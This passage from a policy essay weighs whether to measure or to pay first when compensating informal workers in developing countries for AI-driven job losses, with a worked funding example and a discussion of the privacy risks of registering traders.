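The centre considers reform worthwhile with or without AI, because developing countries are on course to create only 420 million jobs for the 1.2 billion young people who will reach working age over the next decade. Many of the remaining 800 million or so would take informal work, so they would not appear in the unemployment figures.

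### Measuring first or paying first

If a fund is meant to compensate people for harm from AI, there is a good case for improving the data before dividing the money. Otherwise the countries with the best registers can prove the most losses, and informal workers get nothing because nobody has counted them. Governments might also spend years retraining workers whose jobs AI was not threatening, or miss an occupation that was collapsing.

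Errors in labour data can also harm other policies. In *The labour-market data hole that threatens to skew monetary policy*, UBS economist Paul Donovan warns that falling survey response and unrecorded side jobs could make households look poorer than they are. Central banks might then stimulate an economy that doesn't need it and push up prices. Donovan writes mainly about rich countries, but a similar mistake is possible in Brazil or Mexico if officials judge household incomes from registers, which leave out informal earnings.

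Waiting most harms people without savings. A household that loses half its income may sell its tools or take a child out of school long before a survey is ready. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the scientific panel's findings (UN News, 2026). He was calling for shared rules on AI, not payments to workers, but the worry about acting too late applies to both. The Center for Global Development argues that the social protection reforms it proposes would be necessary even if AI turned out to be no more disruptive than cash machines.

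Much of this disagreement depends on what the money is for. A government can pay a food seller a cash transfer, or treat her when she is ill, without knowing why her income has fallen. But it needs evidence of AI's effects if the payment is meant to compensate for harm from AI, if AI companies are to fund it, or if countries are to receive shares in proportion to the harm.

Suppose a donor has $60 million for the invented country. Divided among all 6 million informal workers, that is $10 each. Divided among only the 100,000 displaced clerks, it is $600 each. If the donor also includes the 300,000 food sellers who lose business when clerks start competing with them, each person gets $150. With better data, the donor could identify these groups and estimate their losses, but would still have to judge whether the sellers have as strong a claim as the clerks, and whether a farmer who was already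 poor has a stronger one.

The donor could also start paying people while it measures their losses. It could begin with modest payments based on low income, use the survey of dismissed clerks sketched earlier to find out who had lost most, and adjust the later payments. That survey, with a comparison group, might cost about $330,000, roughly 0.5 per cent of this fund. The donor would still need a general household survey to find people who had never held a registered job.

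### The risks of being counted

Registering more informal workers is one way to close the gaps, and it could also give them access to pensions, credit and emergency payments. But tax officials could use a list of street traders' names, phone numbers and pitches to send them bills, and police could use it to clear them off a pavement. Avoiding registration may therefore be sensible for a trader without a permit or a migrant without papers.

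AI makes such lists easier to exploit. The World Bank finds that tax authorities are already keen users of AI, including in enforcement, and warns that people are more vulnerable to AI monitoring where institutions are weak. The United Nations panel describes AI systems that can monitor each person in a whole population. Linking tax, phone and survey records would help researchers follow displaced workers, but it could also help officials find people with good reason to hide.

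These fears can make the statistics less accurate. If traders believe that an interviewer will pass their answers to the tax office, they may understate their earnings or refuse to take part. A survey could then show informal incomes falling when people had only come to trust interviewers less. A household survey needs far less personal information than a register, since a statistical office can remove names before analysing the answers. A government that builds a register for benefits could ban tax and police agencies from using it, although a later government could lift the ban. Informal workers might reasonably want to see such a law enforced before they sign up.

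Registering for a benefit also differs from registering as a business. Someone could join a health scheme by giving her identity and address, without declaring what she sells or where. This would protect her better, but the scheme's records would be of little use for studying how AI affects her work.

Statistical offices may object that they have more urgent things to measure. An office that cannot afford a regular labour force survey may also lack recent figures on food prices, harvests or child deaths, and its government may need those more than an estimate of how many clerks chatbots have replaced. According to the World Bank, government records in many developing countries are scattered across paper-style documents, old computer systems and the knowledge of individual staff. An office asked to link its employment register to a survey might first need years to put the register in order.

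This is a strong objection to a separate programme of AI statistics, but a weaker one to better surveys of work in general. Questions about earnings, second jobs and self-employment would also help a government respond to a drought or a rise in fuel prices, and a few questions on AI could go into the same interview. If international bodies want to compare AI's effects across countries, they could pay for the extra interviews, so that a poor country would not have to give up other statistics, such as maize prices, to count displaced clerks.
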